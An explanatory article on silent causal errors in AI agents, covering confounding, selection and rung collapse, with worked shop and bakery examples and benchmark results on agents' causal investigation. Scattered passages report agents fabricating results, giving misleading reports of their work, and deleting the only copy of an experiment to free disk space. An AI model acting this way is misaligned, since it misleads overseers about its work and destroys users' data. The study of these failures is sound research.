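# Silent causal errors in multi-step AI reasoning

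## Reasoning chains, causal claims and silent failure

A silent causal error is a false judgment about cause and effect that an AI system makes partway through a multi-step task, relies on in later steps, and never reveals in its result. The problem mainly concerns large language models, text-generating programs that people now use for multi-step work such as repairing software or analyzing scientific data. Research on it draws on two older fields. Causal inference, a branch of statistics, explains what a causal claim is and why data can mislead people about it. Dependable computing, the engineering of systems that people must be able to trust, provides the terms for describing how systems fail.

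### Steps, traces and trajectories

Suppose the owner of a small bakery asks an AI assistant on a Friday to find out why online orders have dropped that week and to fix the problem. The assistant finds in the order log that the drop began on Monday, and in the website's change history that a new banner went up the same day. It writes that the banner is putting customers off and takes it down. The following Tuesday it checks the log again, finds orders back at their usual level, and reports the problem fixed. But the banner had put nobody off. Orders had dropped because the local schools were on holiday that week and many regular customers had gone away. The owner had put up the banner, an advertisement for children's cakes, because of the same holiday.

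The assistant is an *agent*, a model that acts through tools, observes the results and decides what to do next. A *step* is one unit of its reasoning or one action. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) represents each step as a thought, an action and an observation, and calls the ordered sequence of steps a *trajectory*. When the assistant opens the change history, the thought is that something may have changed on Monday, the action is the request to the website, and the observation is the list that comes back. A *reasoning trace* is narrower. It consists of the written steps a model produces on the way to an answer, and a model can produce one without using tools.

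The bakery run is short compared with the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, where software repair took 28 steps on average and work in a computer terminal took 33, with some runs reaching 200.

Saying that an agent "believes" something need not imply that it has a mind. The assistant believes that the banner caused the drop in the sense that this statement is in its context, the text the model reads before each new step, and later steps treat it as true.

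### Association and intervention

The sentence about the banner is a *causal judgment*, a claim about what produced an outcome or what would happen if someone changed something. The order log contained only an *association*, a pattern in recorded data. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) distinguishes the two by the questions they can answer. Sales records can establish that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss, but sales records alone can't establish what would happen if the shop doubled its prices, because earlier price rises happened under particular market conditions.

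P(Y | X) is the chance of Y among cases where X was observed. P(Y | do(X)) is the chance of Y under an *intervention*, when someone sets X from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it. Let X be "the banner is up" and Y be "a slow day". In the log, every day with the banner was slow, so P(Y | X) is 1. P(Y | do(X)) is the share of banner days that would be slow if the owner chose those days by coin toss. In this story the banner has no effect, so that share would be the same as on days without it.

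Two structures often drive these quantities apart:

- A *confounder* is a common cause of two things that makes them vary together even if neither affects the other. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, give the example of people with more bookshelves having less gum disease, because wealth and education bring both bookshelves and dental care.
- A *selection effect* is an association that appears because the data contain only cases that passed some filter. In an example from *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes from Genome-Wide Association Study*, a patient at an ear, nose and throat clinic who has no ear infection is more likely to have a throat infection, even if the two infections are unrelated in the wider population.

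*A structural approach to selection bias* (2004) attributes confounding to a common cause and selection bias to conditioning on a common effect.

The school holiday is a confounder, and the mathematics shows exactly where it does its damage. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, use a standard rule for interventions. Write the joint probability of all the variables as a product, with one factor for each variable given its direct causes. An intervention on X deletes the factor for X and leaves the others alone. If Z is the only common cause of X and Y, the product is P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z), and deleting the middle factor gives the second line below:

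- P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x)
- P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The two formulas differ only in their last factor. In the bakery's log, every day with the banner up is a holiday, whereas a banner put up at random would appear on holidays and term-time days in their usual proportions. Using the second formula also requires the chance that a term-time day with the banner up is slow. The log contains no term-time days with the banner up, and adding more holiday weeks would not provide any.

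### Why agents need causal judgments

A program that only forecasts can rely on associations. Bashir and colleagues point out that yellow fingertips may help predict gum disease, but cleaning them would not cure it. An agent has to choose actions, and every choice depends on a belief about what the action will change. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) presents a formal model in which a decision-maker picks the best intervention according to its own causal beliefs and bears the consequences of any errors in those beliefs.

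*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (Song and Cai, 2026) applies the same point to language-model agents. A retail agent may learn accurately from many records that a payment update comes before a shipment, and still predict the wrong result when the agent itself changes the payment. Song and Cai prove that if a hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome, even the best predictor fitted to the observed records can have an error that stays above a fixed floor once the agent intervenes. In their linear case, the floor is γ²‖Vμ‖², regardless of the amount of data. Here γ is the strength of the hidden factor's effect on the outcome, and Vμ measures how far the intervention shifts that factor's average contribution.

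Richens and Everitt prove that any agent that performs nearly as well as possible across a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The proof covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not alter the environment, such as classifying images, so it excludes most of what agents do with tools. It makes it plausible, but does not prove, that an agent needs causal knowledge in the bakery.

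Acting does give an agent evidence that a passive forecaster lacks. The assistant intervened by taking the banner down, and orders recovered. But it did this only once, and the holiday was ending at the time, which could also explain the recovery. An agent may also see only part of the evidence. In *CausalGame* (2026), a set of games that tests agents' causal thinking, the agent observes only the drones that survived.

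Halpern and colleagues describe an extreme case, an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day because it believes the sun would otherwise not rise. The tribe never skips a day, so every sunrise fits the belief. Halpern and colleagues call this a *steady state*, in which the action that looks best under the current beliefs produces only feedback that those beliefs can explain. They contrast it with the story of a colonial governor in India whose causal belief was also false, but led to actions that produced evidence against it. He paid a bounty for dead cobras, so residents began breeding snakes for the money. Some escaped, and the governor saw from the rising number of cobras that the policy had misfired.

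### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) set out definitions that researchers still use in work on AI agents. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error.

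In the bakery example, the fault is the inference that one event caused the other because both happened on Monday. The fault could also be placed earlier, in whatever part of the model's training made that inference likely, which is presumably why the definition leaves room for judgment. The error is the false statement about the banner, now stored in the context. The failure occurs when the owner receives a wrong report. If the assistant had come across the school calendar in time and corrected itself, there would have been a fault and an error but no failure. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never lead to a failure, because the system overwrites them, never uses them, or has enough redundancy to absorb them.

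Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, apply these terms to language-model agents and find that integrity checks, a classical safeguard, are much less effective there. An integrity check shows only that nothing has corrupted stored data since the system saved it. An agent's memory can pass that check and still contain a falsehood. The sentence about the banner, for example, is stored exactly as the model wrote it, so no checksum will flag it.

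Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish *detected* errors from *latent* ones, and *signaled* failures, which come with a warning, from *unsignaled* ones. The bakery run contains a latent error that leads to an unsignaled failure. They use "silent failure" to mean that the system delivers no service at all. A fail-silent system is fairly well-behaved, since it stops producing output when it would otherwise give bad answers. Recent writing on AI agents uses "silent failure" for nearly the opposite, a system that keeps producing output when the output is wrong.

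### Three senses of "silent"

That recent usage is itself loose. It covers three conditions, and a failure can meet one without meeting the others.

An error can be silent in the sense that nothing in the result shows that anything went wrong. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) uses "silent" this way for the calls an agent makes to other programs. Most broken calls return an error, time out or send back malformed data, but a silent one does none of these.

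In a silent failure, neither the agent nor any overseer, human or automated, notices the problem when it happens. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a study of one personal-assistant system in daily use, counts a failure as silent if its error signal never reaches a human in a form they can act on. The signal may well exist. One component of the system ran in a degraded mode for five days while nobody read the line in its log that recorded this.

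A test or grader can give flawed work a passing score. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines agent-written code that passed its tests but contained security flaws.

One run that Wang and colleagues analyze meets only the "nobody notices" condition. An agent in a simulated software company had to get the location of a code repository from a colleague named Alex Turner, copy the repository and start a server. It renamed the account it was logged in with to "Alex Turner" and sent its question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The trajectory contained evidence of the mistake, but Wang and colleagues record no detection or response. The output was not clean, since the agent had copied nothing and started no server, and the run did not count as a success.

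Even a single paper can use "silent" in two senses that exclude each other. Rahman and colleagues formally define a silent failure as a run that ends on a correct step without solving its task, so it cannot have a passing score. But they also use "silent" for a run that the benchmark counted as solved, although the agent had deleted the only copy of an experiment to free disk space.

The most useful general definition of a silent failure is one that produces no error signal and that no one notices when it happens. Whether the output also received a passing score is better treated separately, partly because there is often no score outside benchmarks. Whether a failure is silent also depends on who is watching. Wu borrows the idea of *differential observability* from cloud computing research, where it describes an application having problems that its monitor does not detect. The bakery's owner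 thought the problem was solved, but a teacher among the customers would probably have spotted the mistake at once.

### Crashes and concealment

*MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for systems of cooperating agents, separates explicit failures, which stop the run or return a visible error, from silent semantic failures, in which the run finishes but its content is wrong. About three quarters of the failures it recorded were silent.

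The boundary is less firm than it sounds, because surrounding software can hide a crash. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed runs of one agent system and found that in 26 of them the model provider's content filter had shut down the coordinating agent. In 25 of those, the *harness*, the software that runs the model and its tools, still printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A language model can also hide a failure. In Wu's system, a logging bug saved an error page in place of news items. The model turned the page into an analysis of a "platform crisis" at the AI company Hugging Face, which the user received as a routine digest. Wu calls this behavior *fail-plausible*.

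Deliberate concealment differs from silent error. Avižienis and colleagues classify human-made faults by objective (malicious or not) and by intent (deliberate actions or unwitting mistakes). Intent is hard to establish for a language model, but a workable substitute is to check whether the trajectory shows that the agent had information that the work failed and reported something else. Rahman and colleagues found agents that fabricated a result instead of computing it, which is close to concealment. Some cases are unclear. Wang and colleagues describe a verifying agent that noted that certain distances were "simulated" but still reported the corresponding gyms as verified.

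Comparing an agent's report with its trajectory can expose a fabricated result, but it would not have exposed the bakery assistant's error, because the assistant concealed nothing and its report agrees with every conclusion it had reached. The school calendar would have exposed the error, but the assistant never opened it.

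## How a wrong causal judgment can look right

The bakery assistant's statement about the banner was a *plausible but wrong causal judgment*. Such a judgment fits the evidence the agent has seen, reads coherently and predicts the recorded data, but is wrong about what happens when someone intervenes. The bakery log was too small to measure the error, but the constructed example below has enough data to calculate both what an agent expects and what will really happen.

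### The slow service

An online shop runs a web service that is slow in some hours. The service has an optional feature, a panel of product suggestions, which staff switch on mainly when many customers are visiting. The records cover 1,000 hours:

| Traffic | Feature | Hours | Slow hours | Share slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | On | 320 | 160 | 50% |
| Busy | Off | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Quiet | On | 120 | 12 | 10% |
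| Quiet | Off | 480 | 48 | 10% |
| All | On | 440 | 172 | 39.1% |
| All | Off | 560 | 88 | 15.7% |

The shop asks an agent to find out why the service is slow and fix it. The agent looks at all the hours together and finds that 39.1% were slow when the feature was on, compared with 15.7% when it was off. It concludes that the feature is slowing the service, so it removes the feature and deletes the customer data it had stored. The agent expects about 16% of hours to be slow from now on.

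In fact 26% will be slow, exactly as before. Customers will keep arriving as they did, so 40% of hours will be busy and 60% quiet, with or without the feature:

- P(slow | do(on)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.26
- P(slow | do(off)) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.26

The agent's comparison gave the same two percentages different weights. Busy hours make up 73% of the hours with the feature on, but only 14% of the hours with it off:

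- P(slow | on) = 0.5 × 0.727 + 0.1 × 0.273 = 0.391
- P(slow | off) = 0.5 × 0.143 + 0.1 × 0.857 = 0.157

The judgment would pass most of the checks an analyst might run. If the hours are independent of each other, the gap is about eight standard errors wide, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. A rule learned from half of the records would predict the other half about equally well. Another 10,000 hours of records would only make the wrong number more precise. The causal explanation is also plausible, because working out suggestions takes computing power.

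Splitting the hours by traffic would have exposed the mistake, because the feature makes no difference among busy hours or among quiet ones. The bakery assistant could not do this, but here the records include busy and quiet hours, each with and without the feature.

Even so, the split settles the matter only with some outside knowledge. Suppose the records listed the load on the database instead of the traffic, with the same numbers. The agent could then interpret the four rows as a mechanism in which the feature raises the load and the load slows the service. Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, compare these two structures, a chain (V₁ → V₂ → V₃) and a fork (V₁ ← V₂ → V₃). In both, V₁ and V₃ vary together, and the link between them disappears among cases with the same value of V₂. The two are *Markov equivalent* by the standard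 definition, meaning that they imply the same independences, although Roy and Parbhoo deny this at one point. If the chain were true, removing the feature really would bring slow hours down to 15.7%. Knowing that customers come for their own reasons and that staff respond to them rules out the chain in the shop. Switching the feature on and off at random would also rule it out.

### False facts and arithmetic slips

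The agent read the log and calculated the percentage correctly. If it had misread 440 hours as 540 or made an error in the division, anyone could have caught the mistake by opening the log or redoing the calculation. Its claim that the feature was to blame can't be checked this way.

In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) sorted 1,000 flawed reasoning steps from small language models by hand. In ordinary runs, 60.3% of the flawed steps were calculation errors, 25.2% were hallucinations (fabricated information), and 14.3% were logical leaps (invalid inferences). Blaming the feature would count as a logical leap. The proportions come from school mathematics, trivia and science questions, so they are weak evidence of how common causal errors are in agents' work.

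Unlike most invalid inferences, a causal error also has a conclusion that could easily have been true. Another shop could have the same totals, 39.1% and 15.7%, because its feature really does slow the service. An agent there could write the same reasoning word for word and reach a correct conclusion.

### Other structures with the same appearance

*CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning, sorts mistaken causal claims into ten types. The slow service is a case of confounding. A small change would turn it into *Simpson's paradox*, in which the overall difference is the reverse of the difference in every subgroup. If the feature cut the slow share from 50% to 45% in busy hours and from 10% to 5% in quiet ones, the overall slow share would still be 34.1% with the feature on and 15.7% with it off, even though removing the feature would make the service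 worse.

The same pattern can arise without a confounder. Suppose the feature is a simplified page layout that the system switches on automatically when response times climb. Then the slowness causes the feature to be on, and the agent has reversed cause and effect. An hourly log records both in the same row, so it doesn't show which came first.

Selection can create a difference between groups that doesn't exist in the full data. Suppose the feature is on for 500 hours and off for 500, and 20% of the hours in each group are slow. To save disk space, the logging tool drops three quarters of the fast hours while the feature is on, and keeps all other hours. The log will then contain 100 slow and 100 fast hours with the feature on, and 100 slow and 400 fast hours with it off. Slow hours make up 50% of the log with the feature on and 20% with it off, even though every entry is accurate.

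An agent can also blame a *proxy*, something that only marks where the real cause is. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, describe a warehouse robot that keeps failing at red shelves and learns to avoid them. The real cause is floor vibration near a conveyor belt, where the red shelves happen to stand. This is confounding again, since location explains both the color and the failures. But proxies are also deceptive because some actions based on them work. Repainting the shelves would not help, but avoiding red ones does prevent failures until someone moves a shelf.

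Finally, an agent may take an improvement after its action as proof that the action worked, as the bakery assistant did. People usually ask for help when things are bad. If the shop calls the agent during a slow hour and the agent checks again at some unrelated time, the chance of finding the service fast is 74% whatever the agent did. Geng and colleagues list two errors that apply here: the *post hoc fallacy*, which treats whatever came first as the cause, and overlooking *regression to the mean*, the tendency of extreme values to be followed by ordinary ones.

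Citing regression to the mean doesn't show that it occurred. In one of Chang and Geng's test cases, a character attributes a training program's apparent success to regression, although there is no control group that could show this. All six language models they tested accepted the reasoning.

### Rung collapse

Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs. From lowest to highest, they are association, intervention and *counterfactuals*, which are questions about what would have happened if something had been different. Chang and Geng use the term *rung collapse* for answering a question on one rung with reasoning from a lower one. The shop asked what would happen if someone removed the feature, which is a question about intervention, but the agent answered with 15.7%, which measures an association.

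In reasoning traces, rung collapse often appears as an appeal to the past. *RAudit* (2026), a method for auditing models' reasoning, found models citing "historical trends" to support claims about the effect of an intervention. Some did so even when the case described a randomized trial that was sufficient evidence on its own. The conclusion may then be right, although the stated reason is weaker than the one available. *RAudit* also found models that said "other factors" might explain an association but did not name any. Such a general warning would have done little to help the agent in the shop, which needed to consider traffic specifically.

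People make the same substitution. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, often describe purely associational evidence in the language of interventions. The ladder sorts questions by the kind of evidence they need, but the paper cautions that having the right kind of evidence does not guarantee a unique answer. Switching the feature off for one hour is an intervention, but it would leave the shop almost as uncertain as before.

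Chang and Geng report rung collapse in 0.9% to 17.3% of cases, depending on the model. Their questions were written so that the associational answer is wrong, and each model's rate of rung collapse almost exactly matches its share of wrong answers. The reported rates therefore count only the collapses that led to a wrong answer, although the definition of rung collapse doesn't require one.

Some of the benchmark's labels are also debatable. All six models agreed that Germany's hyperinflation in the early 1920s resulted from printing money to pay war reparations. The benchmark marks this as an error because the story includes no comparison with governments that chose a different policy. The story's evidence is indeed too weak to prove the judgment. But the models were not clearly wrong about what stopping the printing would have done, since it would very probably have prevented hyperinflation.

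### Right for the wrong reasons

A grader that checks only answers will miss rung collapse when it leads to the correct answer. Several recent benchmarks are designed to measure how often a correct answer lacks proper support, but none separates causal mistakes from other weak reasoning.

In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026) planted faults in data pipelines and asked agents to find them. In their worked example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of the correct $127 million because a table several steps upstream supplies the previous day's exchange rates. Two agents name that table as the cause, but only one has inspected the exchange rates and the payments and followed the path to the dashboard. The other guessed after reading only the dashboard figure and a build log.

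Kwok and colleagues count a correct answer as unsupported if the agent inspected less than half of the objects on the accepted path from cause to symptom. For seven commercial models, an average of 18% of correct answers were unsupported. This method can wrongly count an answer as unsupported when the agent took a valid alternative route, and it doesn't detect when an agent opens the right files and then ignores them.

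A similar share appears in cloud computing. In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models correctly named at least one service at fault in 76.0% of cases, but connected it to the symptom by a verified causal path in only 61.5%. About one in five correct diagnoses therefore lacked a correct account of how the fault caused the symptom.

In software repair, *AgentLens* (2026) classified 10.7% of passing runs as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent reached a correct result through a weak process such as brute-force trial and error. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models. Advani found flawed reasoning behind far more correct answers, 50% to 69%, but tested three small, old models and applied a strict standard. A four-step trace counts as flawed if one step is entirely wrong, even if the other three are perfect. In Advani's example, a model asked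 for 15% of 80 multiplies 80 by 0.2 and writes 12, which is correct because the two errors cancel out.

If the faulty component in a test case also shows the strongest symptom, simple correlation will find it, so a correct answer is no evidence of causal reasoning. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) tested 11 diagnosis methods on harder cases, and their first answer was right only 21% of the time on average. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) also uses faults whose symptoms appear far from the cause, and asks models for the path the fault took as well as its origin. A model that only picked the most conspicuous component will usually have trouble giving that path.

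### Reward entrenchment

Training can also reward a wrong causal judgment. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces many attempts at a task, and training makes attempts like the ones that earn a reward more likely. The reward often depends only on the final answer, so a correct outcome from an incorrect causal model, which Chang and Geng call *spurious success*, earns the same reward as one from a sound causal model. Training then reinforces the incorrect causal model, and the learner relies on it more until conditions change and it fails. They call this *reward entrenchment*.

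This combines two claims. The first is that reward cannot distinguish the two kinds of success. This follows from the setup, because a reward that depends only on the answer is the same for any two reasoning traces that end in the same answer.

The second claim, that commitment to the wrong model grows, holds only if the AI already used the associational shortcut more often than sound reasoning. In the simplest mathematical model of this training, each trace i has probability πᵢ and an adjustable score θᵢ, and a higher score makes the trace more likely. The average update to θᵢ is proportional to πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where rᵢ is the reward for the trace and r̄ is the average reward. If two traces earn the same above-average reward, the more common one gets the larger update and extends its lead. Training therefore entrenches whichever was more common at the start, the shortcut or sound reasoning.

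The best measurements come from mathematics. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a second model to check solutions with correct answers from three models, and found invalid steps in 20% to 40% of them. They then trained one model with rewards for correct answers. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its correct solutions stayed at about 30%. This supports the claim that rewarding answers fails to remove flawed reasoning, but not a strong version of entrenchment, in which the share would grow. When Ding and colleagues penalized flawed solutions as if their answers were wrong, the model improved more slowly at first but ended up better at competition problems.

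Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that reward on answers does favor sound reasoning. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning reaches the correct answer, β the same chance for flawed reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. For a large group of attempts, the average *advantage*, the standardized reward that drives the update, is then:

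- for sound reasoning, (1 − p)(α − β)/σ
- for flawed reasoning, −p(α − β)/σ

Training reinforces sound reasoning whenever α is greater than β. Wen and colleagues assume that it is, because models have learned strong logical habits from their training text. The assumption is reasonable in mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. For causal questions, it depends on which questions are used in training. If association and causal reasoning lead to the same answers, α equals β and both expressions are zero, which is the case Chang and Geng have in mind. If association gives the wrong answers, as in *CausalT5k*, α exceeds β and training does reinforce sound reasoning.

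### The separation theorem

Chang and Geng also offer a theorem meant to show that reward on outcomes cannot correct a false causal belief in a confounded environment, whereas recording the results of interventions can. The first half rests on five premises:

1. A variable C causes both X and Y, and X has no effect on Y. In the shop, C is traffic, X the feature and Y slowness.
2. The learner cannot observe C.
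3. The data are *faithful* to the causal structure, meaning that no effects happen to cancel out exactly. The influence of C therefore shows up as an association between X and Y.
4. The learner's reward depends only on X and Y.
5. The learner is able to represent the false hypothesis that X causes Y.

The reward gives the learner no reason to reject the false hypothesis. With the traffic column missing, the shop's records reduce to four counts: 172 slow and 268 fast hours with the feature on, and 88 slow and 472 fast hours with it off. In one model, the feature causes slowness, with a 39.1% chance of a slow hour when it is on and 15.7% when it is off. In another, something unseen drives both the feature's use and the slowness. Both models reproduce all four counts exactly, so any reward for predicting slowness from the feature will be the same for both.

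For the second half, Chang and Geng add a log of what happened when the agent itself set X. When X is set from outside, the rate of slowness is 26% whatever its value, so a learner that expects 39.1% or 15.7% is repeatedly wrong. In their method, repeated errors like these start a search for a hidden common cause. This half needs further premises, mainly that the agent can set X independently of its usual causes and does so often enough. Even then, the learner can reject the arrow from X to Y but cannot learn from these data that the hidden cause is traffic.

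### Learners that set X themselves

Chang and Geng state the first half for "any RL algorithm" whose reward depends only on X and Y. But a reinforcement learner normally chooses its own actions, so if X is the action, the learner is intervening and its ordinary rewards contain interventional data.

Another theorem in the same paper supports this objection. Under that theorem, when an agent's own control signal determines X, independently of whatever normally influences X, the outcomes follow P(Y | do(X)). Consider a learner that switches the feature on or off by coin toss each hour and earns a reward for every fast hour. It will find that 74% of hours are fast whether the feature is on or off, and 1,000 hours are enough to make a real gap of 23 percentage points unmistakable. It needs no causal diagram and no log of interventions beyond its record of actions and rewards. The first half of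 the earlier theorem therefore needs a sixth premise, that X varied for reasons connected to C. The proof relies on this premise, since it concerns what the learner can rule out "from observational data alone", but the theorem omits it.

With that premise added, the result still covers many learners:

- Models that learn only from records of what others did. This includes copying human operators and reinforcement learning on stored logs. The records may contain reports of experiments, however, and then they carry some interventional information. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), learners trained only on passive data could still acquire strategies for experimenting, particularly when the data included explanations. The paper also cautions that confounding remains a challenge for such learners.
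- Models that train on written causal questions with an answer key. They choose an answer but never set the X in the story. All their interventional information has to come through the key, so they learn nothing about the difference when the associational answer is also the correct one.
- Agents whose actions depend on the hidden cause. An agent that switches the feature off whenever few orders are coming in behaves much like the shop's staff, and its own records will be confounded in the same way. It can correct for this if it also records what it based each decision on, and compares only hours in which it had seen the same thing.

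Chang and Geng tested the theorem in a simulation with 500 episodes and 20 repetitions. The learner rewarded only on outcomes ended up 99% confident in the false effect, while the confidence of the learner using their method fell to 1% within about 50 episodes, and its total losses were 38 times smaller. Under the theorem's assumptions, only the second learner records the results of interventions, so the gap mostly reflects the value of those results. An ordinary learner that set X at random might close much of the gap.

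The agent in the shop could set X, but it did so only once, like the bakery assistant. After deleting the stored data, it could not simply switch the old feature back on for a comparison.

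## How well current models find causes by investigation

The strongest current models rarely get a causal question wrong when it specifies what to change and what to measure, but they fail about half the time or more when they have to choose the tests themselves. The shop asked its agent why the service was slow, so the agent had to work out which of many possible causes to test. If the shop had asked whether removing the feature would make slow hours rarer, an agent able to run experiments would only have had to compare how often slow hours occurred with and without the feature.

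### Questions that name the comparison

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities in artificial worlds, each with a hidden causal model that determines the result of every possible experiment. In ACED-Query, one half of the benchmark, an agent reads a scenario about a subject such as hospital data or education. It then has four turns to request records, request the results of interventions, and answer. Fifty of the questions name a relationship and ask for a yes or no about it. Models that guessed without data were right about half the time. With data, nine of 17 models reached 96% or more under at least one agent design, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered every question correctly.

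In harder questions, the agent must list all the causes of a variable, or choose an action that improves one outcome without harming another. Claude Opus 5.5 got 94% of these right. Accuracy also depends heavily on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 77% when it worked from a single prompt and could write code, but 41% under a design that splits planning, analysis and interpretation into stages.

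Often an analyst can't experiment and has to judge whether the existing records can answer the question. A causal effect is *identifiable* if the causal structure allows someone to calculate it from enough observational data. In the shop, the feature's effect was identifiable from the records only with the traffic column.

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) gave 12 models tasks of this type, each with a story, a data table and analysis tools. Every model recovered the causal structure from the story almost perfectly. The models differed in judging whether that structure allowed an answer, and their most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect was identifiable when it was not. The false claim usually relied on an *instrument*, a variable that influences the treatment and affects the outcome only through it. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, irrigation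 increases soil erosion, and an unrecorded soil property affects both irrigation and erosion. The subsidy is an instrument that provides some information about the effect of irrigation, but it generally determines the average effect only under further assumptions, such as that irrigation adds the same amount of erosion on every farm.

Models that answered nearly every identifiable question correctly declined to answer only about half of the unanswerable ones. GPT-6 Astra did best on an exam modeled on real datasets, passing 96.1% of the right-or-wrong tasks, and it passed 90.4% on a harder exam. The models also overstated their precision, since their 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. In three quarters of the misses, the estimate was good but the interval was too narrow.

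### Repairing a failing system

ACED-Repair, the other half of Chen and colleagues' benchmark, tests whether an agent can find out why a system's output has dropped and recommend a fix. The system might be a greenhouse, a data center or a clinical ward. The agent can choose among about 25 controls and read 26 signals. Some controls, called *levers*, act on the cause. The rest relieve symptoms, do harm or do nothing.

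In one greenhouse, the irrigation runs at 12.1 pulses a day when 25.6 would be best. This makes a nutrient unavailable to the plants and damages their leaves. Three treatments relieve the damage without fixing the cause. Canopy temperature and soil moisture vary with yield only because of a hidden difference between planting groups, but the correlation makes them look relevant. Correcting the irrigation raises a typical unit's weekly yield from about 690 to about 1,040 grams per square meter.

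The agent has 15 experiments and 32 turns. It can measure 400 units as they currently run or set any combination of controls on 400 fresh units, and it can analyze the results with code. On each turn, it sees only the task description, the latest result, and the notes it wrote on the previous turn.

Chen and colleagues grade the recommended fix on the system's true output. The agent never sees this, only a reported output that usually follows it. Let U(a) be the expected true output under fix a, U(∅) the output if nobody changes anything, and a* the best fix that an automatic search can find. The share of the possible benefit that a fix recovers is then:

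B(a) = max(0, (U(a) − U(∅)) / (U(a*) − U(∅)))

A fix passes if B(a) is at least 0.9. In the greenhouse, a fix that raised the yield to 1,000 grams would recover about 310 of the possible 350 grams, or 0.89, and fail. The agent must also explain the problem by naming a signal that marks the hidden cause, listing the signals that only look causal, and stating the direction of each lever's effect. Chen and colleagues *accept* an answer if the fix passes and the explanation scores at least 0.8.

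GPT-6 Astra's answers met this standard in 43% of worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol's in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5's in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and every open-weight model did so in fewer than 4%. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the three best models on the harder questions in ACED-Query, well ahead of both GPT-6 models. Success on questions framed by someone else is therefore a poor predictor of success at investigation.

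The results are better if the explanation doesn't count. The worlds come in nine causal structures, and the last three columns below give the percentage of worlds in which each model's fix passed:

| Structure | What misleads the agent | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | A signal that only varies with the output looks like its cause | 61 | 61 | 53 |
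| Selection | The records include only units that passed a filter | 56 | 50 | 58 |
| Confounded reversal | The records favor moving a control the wrong way | 56 | 39 | 38 |
| Instrument only | The cause is hidden and only one setting reaches it | 83 | 61 | 65 |
| Surrogate trap | One control improves the reported output but not the true output | 78 | 72 | 72 |
| Dose window | Too little and too much of the right treatment both fail | 72 | 61 | 37 |
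| Synergy pair | Two controls work mainly in combination | 61 | 50 | 3 |
| Competing causes | Two independent causes each explain part of the loss | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Hidden subtype | A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another, and there is a second cause | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 come from 540 worlds. The other two models made only 18 attempts at each structure, so 6% means one success. Results also vary between runs. In three runs on the same 54 worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol's acceptance rate was 43%, 22% and 31%.

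The best models get past confounding and selection about half the time, but every model struggles when a problem has a second cause. In worlds with competing causes, agents rarely recommend a fix for both. A likely reason is that correcting one cause produces a real improvement, which seems to confirm that the agent has found the problem. In three of the worlds with hidden subtypes, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote exactly the right policy for the two subgroups but left out the fix for the other cause.

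### Where the investigations stop

Chen and colleagues could grade every experiment an agent ran as if it had been the final recommendation. This shows how far each investigation got. The table gives the percentage of worlds in which a model reached each point, on its first run:

| Model | Tested a lever on its own | Tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Accepted |
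|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| All 12 models | 55 | 49 | 20 | 20 | 11 |

The GPT-6 models nearly always find a lever but often fail to find a second control or the right dose. Claude Opus 5.5 more often fails earlier, without ever testing a lever by itself. Agents that ran a working fix then recommended it 95% of the time, but only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct explanation.

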